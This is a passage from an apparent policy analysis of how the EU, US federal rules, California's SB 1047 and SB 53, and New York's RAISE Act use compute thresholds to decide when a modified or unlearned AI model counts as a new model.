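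For unlearning, the strength of the intervention also looks like a more promising measure than compute. A firm can make RMU push the model's internal signals further from their normal values without using any more compute, and the model should then lose more knowledge. A regulator could vary the size of this push, the number of layers and the amount of text, and test which of them predicts how much knowledge the model loses.

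There are two obstacles to using the approach of Pacchiardi and colleagues to study removals. They advise regulators to concentrate on the most popular methods, and unlearning is not among those they name. Their fourth step uses capability profiles, which would hardly change if a model lost its knowledge of virology. A study of removals would also need to test the model on the removed subject, preferably again after further training.

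### The Commission's reply

The European Commission calls the one-third criterion "primarily forward-looking" because it expects modifiers to use more compute over time, and says its approach may change. It may in future consider benchmark results when deciding whether a model is general-purpose, and it could do the same for modifications.

The prediction is a fair answer to the complaint that almost nobody meets the test, but it holds only if the compute for modifications grows faster than the compute for original training. Chen and colleagues present their work as a blueprint for many other institutions because it needs so little compute. If others follow it, large modifications could become common without coming any closer to a third of the original training compute. The prediction also doesn't help with removals, because a firm will not need more compute to do a poor job of removing knowledge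 from a model.

### Compute triggers in the United States

The United States has also used compute thresholds. In 2023, Executive Order 14110 introduced federal reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. A compute threshold can therefore vary with the danger of the subject. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

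California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, with a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would also have counted as covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That was 30% of the 10^26 operations used to train the smallest covered models, close to the Commission's third. Because the threshold was a fixed amount, it would have been only 3% for a model trained with ten times as many operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting among other things that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

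In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or other material modifications that the developer applies to an earlier model. Neither hypothetical model reaches that threshold. The model in Case B would need another 27 trillion tokens of training to reach it.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase or attach a compute figure to it, so a developer that removed biology knowledge from its own frontier model would have to judge whether the change was substantial. An outsider who did the same to a downloaded copy would probably have no such duty, because the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has itself used, or intends to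 use, enough compute to train a frontier model. In the EU, the outsider, rather than the original developer, has to ask whether its edit created a new model.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.
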